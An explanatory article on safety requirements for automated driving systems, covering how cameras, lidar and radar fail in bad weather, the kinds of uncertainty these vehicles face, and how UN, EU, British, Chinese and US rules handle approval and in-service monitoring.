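# Safety requirements for automated driving on public roads: robustness to uncertainty and sensor error

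## What an automated vehicle does, and what it cannot know about the road

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is active, with no human supervising. Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco and Los Angeles use one. An ADS has to choose its speed and path using sensor readings that contain errors. Parked vans and bends can hide people from it, and it cannot be sure what drivers and pedestrians will do next. Its designers also cannot anticipate everything it will encounter. Safety requirements for automated driving, whether they come from a regulator, an engineering standard or the people who share the street, are largely an attempt to keep the risk tolerable despite these uncertainties.

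### Driver assistance and automated driving

Most cars that can steer themselves along a motorway have driver assistance, not an automated driving system (ADS). Driver assistance does part of the driving, but the driver remains responsible for all of it. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rule for driver assistance from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), distinguishes the two by whether a person has to keep watch. A driver using assistance must monitor the road and the system throughout, while an ADS, by definition, manages every situation that can reasonably be expected within its design limits without further input from the driver.

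The driving task here means the moment-to-moment work of driving. UN News (2026), reporting on the UN's regulation for automated driving systems (ADS), lists steering, accelerating, decelerating and signalling. The task also includes watching the surroundings and planning manoeuvres. It excludes strategic effort, so an ADS need not decide where the passenger wants to go, as the US standards body ANSI (2018) explains in a guide to the terms.

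Engineers and lawmakers classify these systems by the six levels in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0, no driving is automated. At Level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 it helps with both, but the human still drives at both levels. From Level 3 upward, the system is an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system drives but can call on a person to take over, a Level 4 system needs no such person within its limits, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere a human could. The scale does not count automatic emergency braking as driving automation, because it intervenes only for a moment. The level describes the feature active at a given time, so one car can be at Level 3 on the motorway and at Level 0 ten minutes later.

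A buyer can learn little from the level without the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website Newly Possible, calls the level and ODD together a promise to the public about what the feature can do. That promise can be narrow, as it is for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system. In the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) list *Autonomous vehicle testing permit holders* (2025), Drive Pilot has permission for certain freeways, in daytime, at up to 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). The permit California DMV announced in 2023 also ruled out city and county streets, construction zones, flooded roads and heavy rain or fog. Waymo's entry in the 2025 list covers named counties and cities at all hours and speeds, in "all rain, fog, and other conditions".

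Drive Pilot's permit also excludes any weather that affects the system's performance. A map and a clock are enough to establish that the car is on a freeway by day, but the car has to use its sensors to detect whether the weather is impairing those same sensors. The UN's global rules raise this difficulty more widely. Under the March 2026 draft, a manufacturer must describe the ODD in terms of weather, lighting and other traffic as well as geography and road type, according to *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), an account by the law firm Sidley.

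### One decision, from sensor to brake

Suppose an automated driving system (ADS) is driving along a city street at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb beside a parked van, 28 metres ahead. In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis on automated driving safety, Adee (2023) describes the system's usual tasks as sense, plan and act, a sequence taken from robotics. It helps to divide this sequence into slightly smaller steps.

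Cameras record images, lidar measures distances with laser light, and radar measures them with radio waves. Perception software then combines these data into an estimate of what is around the vehicle, called the environment model. It finds a cluster of points and pixels that belong together and adds an object to the model: a pedestrian 28 metres ahead, moving left at walking pace. It also adds the van, but the pavement behind the van stays empty in the model because the sensors have no measurements from there.

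Prediction software uses the model to estimate the probability that the pedestrian will keep walking, stop, or jump back. Planning software compares the vehicle's possible paths against those predictions and picks one, in this case staying in the lane and braking. Control software then converts the plan into brake pressure.

The car has little distance to spare. At 50 km/h it covers 13.9 metres every second, so if the brakes take effect half a second after the first usable measurement, it has already travelled 7 metres. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the rate that UNECE uses to define an imminent collision for driver assistance, takes another 19 metres, for a total of 26 of the 28 metres. (A car can brake harder than this on a dry road, but perhaps not on a wet one.) If perception registers the pedestrian two tenths of a second late, the car travels a further 2.8 metres, which is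 more than the distance it had to spare.

Each stage depends on the output of the previous one. If perception leaves the pedestrian out of the environment model, the software cannot predict the pedestrian's path, and even a good planner has no reason to brake. Adee adds that the architecture varies between vehicles. Some developers now train a single neural network that goes from sensor data almost directly to a path, which makes the intermediate results harder to inspect and does not make the underlying problem easier.

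### Four kinds of ignorance

The street scene contains at least four different ways of not knowing something, and they call for different remedies.

Sensor error is any difference between what a sensor reports and what is there. For example, a lidar may measure 28.1 metres to a pedestrian who is 28 metres away, or a camera image may be so washed out that the software finds no pedestrian. These two errors have little in common, which matters a good deal for safety margins.

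Occlusion occurs when something hides part of the road, or a road user, from the vehicle's sensors. For example, a child may be behind a van, and sensors that are working correctly can detect only the van.

The vehicle also cannot measure other people's intentions. If a man is at the kerb with his phone in his hand, it can measure his speed, and his position to within centimetres, but it cannot be sure from these whether he is about to cross, and he may not have decided yet.

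Some phenomena are also non-modelled, meaning that the system's models and training data do not represent them. Adee gives an example from Australia, where Volvo reported that its detection system for large animals could not detect kangaroos because they move irregularly. The sensors measured the kangaroos, but the system had no model that fit their hopping.

### How the sensors measure, and how they fail

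A sensor can fail because part of it has broken, but it can also deliver poor data while working as designed. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the problems of cameras, lidar and radar by whether they originate in hardware, the environment, calibration, software, or a combination of these. A cracked lens is a fault in the strict sense. Fog in front of an intact lens is a triggering condition, which is a circumstance that exposes a functional insufficiency. Functional insufficiencies are performance limits that can cause a hazard even though nothing is broken, and they are the subject of the standard ISO 21448. The catalogue comes with software that simulates 94 such disturbances in recorded data, 41 of them for cameras, but it does not estimate how often they occur.

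**Cameras.** A camera focuses light through a lens and a colour filter onto a chip of light-sensitive pixels, and a processor assembles the image. Colour and shape distinguish a brake light from a traffic light, but the image contains no distances, so software has to estimate them from geometry. A camera depends on the light that reaches it, so it records little detail in darkness, and a low sun or oncoming headlamps can overexpose part of the image. Fog reduces contrast, and raindrops, spray, condensation and dirt on the lens block or blur part of the view.

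Bad weather can completely block a camera's view. *RAF* (2026), a study of combining sensors in bad weather, examined the 58 sequences in K-Radar, a public collection of real drives in different weather, and sorted them by how much of the camera image was still usable. In 9 sequences, snow, rain or fog covered the entire image and no object was visible. The image was partly covered in 28 and clear in 21. These proportions describe the collection, not ordinary driving. The study sorted the sequences this way because K-Radar's own labels, such as "rain" or "fog", did not capture how badly the camera image was degraded. An ODD that a manufacturer writes in terms of light rain and moderate fog has the same weakness.

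There is also evidence from public roads, although it concerns driver assistance and not an ADS. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an investigation by the US road safety agency NHTSA into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone and requires a supervising driver. NHTSA began the investigation in October 2024, after crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the further crashes it found in Tesla's responses, the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Tesla has announced a way of reading the camera chip that it says eliminates the degradation from glare, but NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars. The crashes establish that glare and dust can remove a whole car from the software's estimate of the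 road, but nine crashes among an estimated 2.4 million vehicles do not give a crash rate, especially as NHTSA suspects under-reporting.

**Lidar.** A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing the echoes, though some models compare frequencies instead. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and the pulse travels to the object and back, so a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the object's measured position by about 15 centimetres. A lidar works at night because it emits its own light, but anything in the air that scatters or absorbs that light can degrade its measurements.

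Fog weakens a laser echo exponentially with distance. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset of driving in graded fog, scales the power returned from range R by exp(−2αR), where α measures the fog's density and the factor of 2 accounts for the light crossing the fog twice. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which an object keeps only 5 percent of its contrast. If laser light fades at the same rate as visible light, an object at that distance returns 5 percent of 5 percent, or one four-hundredth, of its clear-air echo. On that assumption, a pedestrian 50 metres away returns one four-hundredth of the clear-air echo in *FogDrive*'s dense fog, where visibility is 50 metres, and about a sixth in its light fog, where visibility is 165 metres.

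Fog droplets also reflect light, and where their reflection is stronger than the object's, the lidar records a point in the fog, nearer than the object. Fog can therefore hide a real obstacle and also produce a false one. *FogDrive*'s numbers are computed, not measured on a road, but its densest setting is not extreme. That setting works out to a loss of about 260 decibels per kilometre, and each 10 decibels is a tenfold loss. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025), a laser design paper that reviews fog measurements, gives 0.2 decibels per kilometre for exceptionally clear air and more than 450 for maritime fog.

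The effect of rain on lidar is harder to establish. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares lidar tests under artificial rain and finds that their results differ. In one test, at 55 millimetres per hour, a vehicle and a pedestrian returned fewer points and weaker echoes. In another, at 20 to 120 millimetres per hour, the number of points fell and then partly recovered in the heaviest rain. In a third, the echoes were weaker but the number of points hardly changed.

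Part of the explanation is that test sites produce different rain at the same setting. A setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced a measured average of 31.2 millimetres per hour at CARISSMA, a German test site, and about 39 at the French PAVIN platform. Nozzles also change the size of the drops, and when Xia and colleagues sampled 45 points in a test area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres, they found the rain uneven even there. A claim that a lidar copes with 50 millimetres per hour therefore means little unless one knows which test site produced the rain.

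Dirt or ice on the lidar's window blocks the beam. Very dark surfaces absorb it, so a black car returns less light than a white one. A wet road can reflect the beam away from the sensor. Spray behind a lorry forms a small, dense cloud that moves with the traffic.

Automotive radar transmits radio waves at about 77 to 79 gigahertz and measures an object's distance, direction and speed from the echo. The wavelength is close to 4 millimetres, which largely explains radar's good reputation in bad weather. Fog droplets have a radius of at most about 15 thousandths of a millimetre, so radar waves pass them almost undisturbed, whereas lidar light has a wavelength of the same order as the droplets and scatters strongly. Darkness and glare do not affect radar. Raindrops, at a millimetre or more, are large enough to have some effect, and Xia and colleagues cite tests in which rain caused scattering,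 false echoes and some loss of signal.

Reflections cause radar's characteristic failure, which is to detect a "ghost", an object that is not there. This happens when waves bounce off a guard rail or tunnel wall and reach the sensor by an indirect path. Water and dirt on the antenna cover also weaken the signal.

Some of the confidence in radar rests on assumption rather than results. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), a study of shared perception between vehicles in bad weather, cites earlier work that found rain and fog had negligible effects on radar but moderate to severe effects on lidar and cameras. It then leaves its radar data unchanged because it had no validated model of how radar degrades. *FogDrive* does the same. This choice is defensible, and better than inventing a false effect, but a system that does well on such data has not been tested with radar degraded by weather.

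**Satellite positioning and maps.** A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Rain, fog and darkness hardly affect it, but it gets no signal in a tunnel, and near tall buildings its position can be wrong by metres because signals that bounce off a façade travel further than direct ones. Many vehicles therefore also compare their lidar or camera data with a stored map. The map can supply information that no sensor on the car can measure, such as the lane layout beyond a bend, but it is out of date as soon as roadworks move a lane. Because the comparison depends on lidar or cameras, fog or snow that degrades their data can make the vehicle's position estimate less accurate at the same time.

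Sensors can also lose calibration when vibration or heat shifts them in their mountings. An error of one degree displaces an object 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres, enough to make a cyclist in the lane appear to be at its edge. The error is hard to notice because it affects every measurement in the same way, so the measurements remain consistent with each other.

### What more data can fix, and what a wider margin can cover

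Engineers have names for the difference between that last example and ordinary noise. Adee separates aleatory uncertainty, which is chance variation in a process, from epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge about it. More data reduce epistemic uncertainty but do not remove chance variation.

If a lidar and a neural network together miss 20 vehicles on a highway in 1,000 independent trials, engineers can estimate the miss rate at 2 percent, give or take about 0.9 percentage points. With 2,000 misses in 100,000 trials, the estimate is ten times more precise, at 2 percent give or take 0.09 points, but the system still misses about one vehicle in fifty. In practice the estimate is less precise than this, because successive images from the same bank of fog are not independent trials. A misaligned sensor, by contrast, produces an error that a technician can correct once a single comparison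 with a surveyed target reveals it. Averaging more readings does not reveal or reduce that error.

The boundary between the two can move. In Adee's account, chance is irreducible only for a given choice of model. Missed detections that look random across all drives may cluster in wet weather once someone records the rain, which makes them more predictable. A better sensor also moves the boundary.

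Occlusion and intentions are harder to classify under this scheme. Engineers can use a million recorded drives to estimate how often a child runs out from behind a parked van, but not to determine whether a child is behind this one. The vehicle might be able to detect that by moving forward a few metres. Experience of other pedestrians improves predictions of what the man at the kerb will do, and the remaining uncertainty is, for the vehicle, a matter of chance.

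Adee uses a third term, ontological uncertainty, for complete ignorance of something relevant. Nobody can state the odds of such an event because nobody has listed it as a possibility. Data help only if they happen to contain the event and somebody notices it.

A larger error margin is the simplest precaution, but it works only when the object is already in the environment model and its error has a known size. If a distance may be wrong by half a metre, the planner can subtract half a metre with little loss. A margin does not help with an object that perception has missed, because there is no distance to subtract from. Perception errors also do not always grow gradually. Adee points out that a neural network can produce irregular outputs after slight changes to its input, so a little more glare may make it miss an object it had detected correctly.

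To allow for a road user it cannot see, the planner needs an assumption rather than a margin. It can assume, for example, that somebody is about to appear from behind a van, and slow down. It can handle uncertainty about people's intentions in the same way, by bounding what a person could physically do in the next second or two. But this can make the car too cautious. If it allows for every movement that every pedestrian could make, it will make little progress on a busy street.

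When a phenomenon has not been modelled, engineers cannot tell whether the margin is large enough or whether it surrounds the right quantity. Some protection is still possible, because a solid body returns a lidar echo even if the software has no class for it. A planner that brakes for any large object in its path can therefore brake for a kangaroo without identifying it. The planner must still have the correct distance and motion for the object, and it must avoid braking for every plastic bag.

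### Why nobody can list every road situation

Extending the list to every situation the vehicle could meet looks like a hopeless way to deal with ignorance, because there are too many to test. If twenty features describe a scene (such as rain, light, road surface and the position of the nearest cyclist) and each has five possible values, there are about 95 trillion combinations. Testing them all at one per second would take about three million years.

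The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because most combinations are harmless or nearly the same as others, and engineers can group and sample them. But grouping can mislead, because the features influence one another. Adee describes how weather changes the road surface, and how the two together change the reflections that reach a sensor. Rain dims the light and also directly makes detection harder. Engineers who group recorded drives by light alone will therefore blame poor light for some missed detections that the rain caused.

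A more serious obstacle is that the list of features is incomplete. Adee's case study of a lidar system for detecting vehicles began with a diagram, drawn from expert knowledge, of what might cause missed detections: occlusion, reflections, weather, and vehicles cut off at the edge of the sensor's field of view. Adee then used a statistical test to search the recorded scenes for misses that these causes did not explain well. The test identified another candidate, traffic density, an ordinary factor that the experts' diagram had left out. Adee added it to the diagram and repeated the analysis. Some of the other puzzling scenes were explained by errors in the human labels used as the truth.

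A search of this kind can find only what is in the recordings, and traffic keeps changing after they end. Adee mentions delivery robots, which are slowly becoming part of traffic, and electric scooters, which were not part of it a decade earlier. If a car's designers had finished their list before scooters arrived, the car would later have encountered a person standing upright and moving at the speed of a bicycle, without pedalling or walking. Adee concludes that this kind of ignorance never disappears entirely during a vehicle's lifetime.

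## What regulators demand

Nobody can list every situation an automated driving system (ADS) will meet, so regulators cannot write a test for each one. The newest rules leave much of the proof to the manufacturer, which must state where the system may drive, argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the vehicles once they are on the road. Countries differ mainly over who checks that argument and whether anyone must check it before the vehicles carry passengers.

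### Two UN texts with different legal force

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UNECE body known as WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADS). UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 treaty, which the United States has joined. The drafters worked on both in parallel so that the technical requirements would match, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

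Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. If more than one-fifth object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it counts as adopted when the period ends in late January 2027 and takes effect that day, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) conflicts with this timetable, as it reported in June that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month.

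The June vote established GTR 26, but it does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of a GTR, and must explain in writing if it finds that it cannot. Members may also keep stricter rules. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) write in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that Canada will probably update its vehicle safety standards in the coming years. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its own regulations.

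A guidance and interpretation document accompanies both texts. It explains how a manufacturer can provide evidence but adds no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the UN's working papers on vehicle rules, lists a version that went to WP.29 in November 2026. Several details below come from proposals for this guidance. These proposals are not law, but they are good evidence of how the drafters read the rules.

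### What the vehicle has to do

*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes the duties that the UN rules set for normal, critical and failure situations. In normal traffic, the ADS must drive safely within its operational design domain (ODD) and obey traffic rules. The January 2026 draft of GTR 26, as quoted by Sidley, says that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The ADS must also detect and respond to any object or event that matters to its driving.

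The duty concerns causing a collision, so a robotaxi does not breach it when another car runs into it at a red light. It is less clear whether the robotaxi breaches the duty if it brakes hard for a radar ghost and the car behind cannot stop. An ADS that brakes for every doubtful echo may cause crashes even if it never hits anything itself.

In a critical situation, when a collision threatens, the ADS must avoid it if possible and otherwise "shall aim to mitigate its severity". In a failure situation, it must control the risk from its own faults. This often means fallback, the ADS's response when it can no longer drive as intended. Fallback aims to reach a mitigated risk condition (MRC), a stable, lower-risk state that is usually a stop. Under amendments prepared for the June vote and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer must describe how each feature responds to failures. The response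 may use fallback, backup systems, or systems of different design, or it may withdraw some automated functions.

Sidley points out that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements for these duties and does not mandate any technology. For the pedestrian beside the parked van, the draft therefore sets no maximum rate of missed detections or minimum gap. The manufacturer has to propose and defend both values.

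The duties that apply to a degraded sensor depend on why it is degraded. Suppose a lidar loses half its range in fog. If the fog is thicker than the ODD allows, the vehicle has left its ODD. If the ODD includes fog of this density, the lost range is a performance limitation. Proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have the manufacturer report a limitation that presents an unreasonable risk, meaning one that is unacceptable by society's standards. If the cause is instead a broken heater behind the lidar's window, the vehicle has a system failure. A separate proposal in the same document would make a loss of redundancy or of driving capability reportable.

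The lidar may deliver much the same data in each of these cases, so the vehicle needs another way to tell them apart. The manufacturer also influences which duty applies, because it writes the ODD. It can turn a performance limitation into an ODD exit by excluding fog. This makes the service less useful, but it makes the safety argument easier, provided the vehicle can detect fog.

An automated vehicle cannot simply switch off when it leaves its ODD. Some features rely on a person, the fallback user, to take over, and others do not. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, the standards body SAE proposed guidance in April 2026 clarifying that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place, in compliance with traffic rules, after an ODD exit. The proposal corrected a draft that suggested a lower standard for one of them.

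Under proposed wording that GlobalAutoRegs describes, a company might extend its service to a new area without changing the ODD if the area lies within the existing limits and the company has considered the conditions there. An unfamiliar street would therefore not automatically count as an ODD exit. The wording makes an exception for places with different traffic laws or driving behaviour. The approach is sensible for a suburb much like its neighbour, but it gives less protection against a local hazard that nobody thought to consider, such as the kangaroos that Volvo's animal detection could not recognise.

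During the drafting, Sentient Futures, an organisation with an expert in the UN working party, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records the reply that an annex already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts also asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. A legal definition that covers everything an ADS might meet can easily require it to respond to things that do not matter. The working party put off the question.

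### What the manufacturer has to do

A manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks. The system covers development, production, deployment and the years afterwards, and according to Sidley's account of the draft, it includes periodic internal and external audits. These audits can establish that engineers investigate a missed pedestrian and that somebody has the authority to stop the fleet, but not that a vehicle will detect the next pedestrian.

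That claim belongs in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, because none of these is sufficient alone. The June amendments also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. If a toolchain leaves radar unaffected by fog, as *FogDrive* does, the manufacturer must document that limitation.

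Each vehicle also carries a data recorder. The June amendments to GTR 26 require it to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 97 metres in the seven seconds before the event. That is usually enough to reconstruct a pedestrian's last steps before a collision, but if a sensor lost its calibration hours earlier, the recording would not capture when that happened.

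After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service by collecting, analysing and reporting safety events on the road. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs, reportable events would include systematic or repeated departures from the driving requirements, departures from how the safety case says remote staff will intervene, and a vehicle's failure to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) when it needs to.

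This reporting duty has a gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of SAE's explanation of a proposed change, the regulation does not require a report when the vehicle reaches an MRC but stops in an unsafe place (a term the regulation does not define), or when it conflicts with other traffic on the way to the stop. For example, a robotaxi that stops just beyond a blind bend has reached an MRC. The manufacturer might still have to report the stop as an unreasonable risk, but only after somebody judges it to be one.

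Regulators would also like warnings that come before a crash. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The researchers used SHRP2, a large collection of recorded human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, to test how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A score of 0.883 means that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time.

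This result is useful for choosing what to count across a fleet, but the measure would make a poor alarm on its own. Normal driving is far more common than crashing, so even a measure that ranks most pairs correctly can produce many warnings for each real crash. The data also come from human drivers, whereas an ADS could score well on distance by keeping a generous distance from every vehicle in its environment model while failing to detect a cyclist.

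### The European Union: a capped market and a first exception

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding rules for the type-approval of ADS in fully automated vehicles. Under type-approval, an authority must approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. The regulation contains technical specifications for the system and a separate annex on how authorities assess it. Manufacturers have had to sell such vehicles under a small-series scheme, which limits registrations in the Union to 1,500 per vehicle type each year.

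The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which took effect on 24 March 2026, is a step towards lifting that limit for automated valet parking, in which a driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and the car parks itself. The regulation adds the technical requirements that the Commission considered necessary before authorities could approve such cars in unlimited numbers. It does not itself repeal the limit or open the EU market to unlimited numbers of robotaxis. It also brings several definitions closer to the UN's and changes how a manufacturer must extend its safety management to suppliers and other organisations involved in the system.

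The parking rules are much more specific than GTR 26. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer may have to set a lower limit for a narrow car park. The car must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that cuts in, crosses, or is in its path in the direction of driving. This absolute duty replaces the 2022 regulation's general rules for emergencies, and the low speed makes it more realistic. A car at 30 km/h stops in about 11 metres with the same half-second delay and moderate braking as in the earlier street example, where the stopping distance was 26 metres.

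The regulation also covers positioning errors. If the car appears to leave its ODD, for instance because its estimated position is briefly wrong, but then confirms that it is still inside, it may continue without going to an MRC. The regulation does not say how long such a "temporary" error may last. If the car recognises damage to itself or misuse by a person, it must go directly to an MRC.

The regulation lists test scenarios and lets the approval authority set the pass criteria. Testers place an object behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps, and in a parking space. They also move objects into the car's path, some of which are hidden at first. These tests address occlusion more directly than a general duty to detect relevant objects does.

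A weakness of these tests is that the manufacturer specifies the test object. The regulation calls it the "smallest relevant object" and defines it as the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect and react to. A system that cannot detect a crawling toddler could therefore be tested with a larger child, unless the authority adds a harder test. Authorities may require additional conditions, so the rigor of the tests depends heavily on their expertise in choosing those conditions.

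### Britain: the careful and competent driver

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. British law already defines careless driving by comparison with a competent and careful driver, so courts have long experience of judging a person's conduct by that standard, but applying it to a fleet is new.

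According to the Scottish Law Commission, the Law Commissions that prepared the reform considered whether a vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer than the average driver. Some of the people they consulted thought all three benchmarks were too low, and the Commissions also discussed whether a standard has to be measurable. Statisticians can estimate the average driver's safety from crash records, but that average includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, so a vehicle that beats it may still drive worse than most people would accept from a sober adult.

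The UK government's *Automated Vehicles Statement of Safety Principles* (2026), a consultation draft from June, treats careful and competent behaviours and safety outcomes under separate headings. A fleet can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might have few injuries per million kilometres but occasionally drive at full speed past a row of parked vans beside a school, which an examiner would fail a learner for doing.

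The UN rules make nearly the same comparison with the adjectives reversed, to a "competent and careful human driver". Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs, this is a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they apply it, taking national differences into account. They may combine several approaches, none of which is presumed to be better. One manufacturer could use a mathematical model of an attentive driver's reactions while another compares crash rates, and both could satisfy the same standard even though nobody could rank their results.

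Britain is likely to use the UN rules for the technical approval of vehicles. Gardner expects the Act to add domestic authorisation, operator licensing and supervision of vehicles in use. Much of that still depends on secondary legislation.

### China: a mandatory standard with dates

China has a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, for cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. It published the standard on 30 July 2026, the same date as the UN treaty notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

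China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rules built on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions. Under the Chinese standard, for example, a Level 3 car whose fallback user does not take over must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside, where it does not obstruct traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe. A Level 4 vehicle must likewise choose among a safe area, the roadside and its own lane, depending on how severe the failure is. These rules give manufacturers less freedom than GTR 26 does and give inspectors specific requirements to test. The ADS also needs to assess its own condition well enough to determine whether it can still change lanes.

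### The United States: certification by the manufacturer, recalls and state permits

American manufacturers do not need federal approval before selling a car. They certify for themselves that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA writes and which cover matters such as brakes, lamps and crash protection. Sidley explains that the law requires these standards to be specific and objective. A broad duty such as not causing a collision would fit poorly into them. According to Sidley, the federal government had no ADS regulation comparable to the EU's as of March 2026.

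Federal control comes mostly after sale. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the owners and repair the vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. Under a standing order, companies must also report certain crashes involving ADS to NHTSA, which would otherwise have to request the data. US law ties motor vehicle safety to protection against "unreasonable risk", so its threshold resembles the one in the UN rules, but the two systems differ in when someone must demonstrate that a vehicle meets it.

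NHTSA is redrafting its guidance for ADS. It opened a public docket on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its presentation to the UN group. The agency intends to publish drafts chapter by chapter, and possible chapters include safety cases, safety management, remote assistance, and the driving behaviours an ADS should master. The guidance will be voluntary. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace today's state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

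For now, states fill part of the gap. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires permits for testing and deployment, and a robotaxi company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Permits can restrict roads, speeds and weather, as Mercedes-Benz's does, and the department can suspend or limit them when it finds a safety problem. This is a form of approval before deployment, but it covers a company's operation in named places rather than a vehicle type across a continent.

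Texas long let companies operate without a comparable permit. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, a company needs state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. It must state, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition, the older name for an MRC, if the ADS fails. The state can suspend or revoke the authorisation of a company whose vehicles endanger the public. Texas's system is much closer to self-certification than California's.

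### Approval before sale and correction afterwards

The argument for approval before sale is that people on the street have not agreed to take part in an experiment. If an authority finds that a car does not slow down in fog, it can refuse approval before anyone is hurt. A recall happens only after somebody notices the defect, possibly because it caused a crash.

Rare failures make the comparison harder. Suppose a flaw causes a dangerous error once in 10 million kilometres on average. A test programme of one million kilometres has only about a 10 percent chance of encountering it. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 300 kilometres a day, would encounter it about every 11 days. Under the EU's limit of 1,500 registrations, a fleet half that size would encounter it about every 22 days. The manufacturer would then have more time to find the flaw between events, but fewer events to learn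 from. Approval will catch gross errors and flaws that engineers know how to provoke, but some other flaws will appear only in service.

Approval can also delay a fix. One UN paper on artificial intelligence, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained driving model as a new version that must be validated and assessed again before the manufacturer sends it to the cars. This protects the public from a hurried update that fixes a problem with glare but breaks something else. It also leaves the known fault on the road for longer, unless the manufacturer can restrict the ODD in the meantime. For example, a temporary ban on automated driving into low sun may be safer than new software.

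The UN rules extend the safety case into in-service monitoring, so that problems can be corrected after approval. Under the 1958 agreement, much depends on the country that grants the approval, because the others recognise its decision. At a session in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to authorities receiving an approval from abroad. Britain answered that they apply only to the granting authority, according to the report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A country may therefore admit vehicles based on a safety case that its own officials are not required to be competent to assess.

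### A safety argument or a fixed test

Manufacturers preferred arguments to tests, and regulators chose arguments partly because some legal requirements cannot be turned into a complete set of tests. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives an example from UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, which requires that the ADS not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A track test can show that the car stops for one pedestrian at one speed, but someone still has to argue that the tested cases represent the foreseeable ones, with figures on how often they occur and how the system performs in them.

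Fixed tests also encourage manufacturers to design for the test. If every authority uses the same dummy, at the same angle and in good light, engineers can tune perception to detect it without improving detection of a child in a dark coat. A test written for lidar may make no sense for a camera-only system. In March 2026, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the draft UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria.

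One objection to safety cases is that they can be long, persuasive and wrong. An inspector can repeat a braking test in an afternoon, but to check a safety case, the inspector has to know whether the scenarios are representative, whether the simulator reproduces sensor errors, and whether the argument omits a cause of failure that would weaken it. The manufacturer usually knows more about all of these than the inspector. Two manufacturers may also define a near miss differently, so their figures cannot be compared even when both report honestly.

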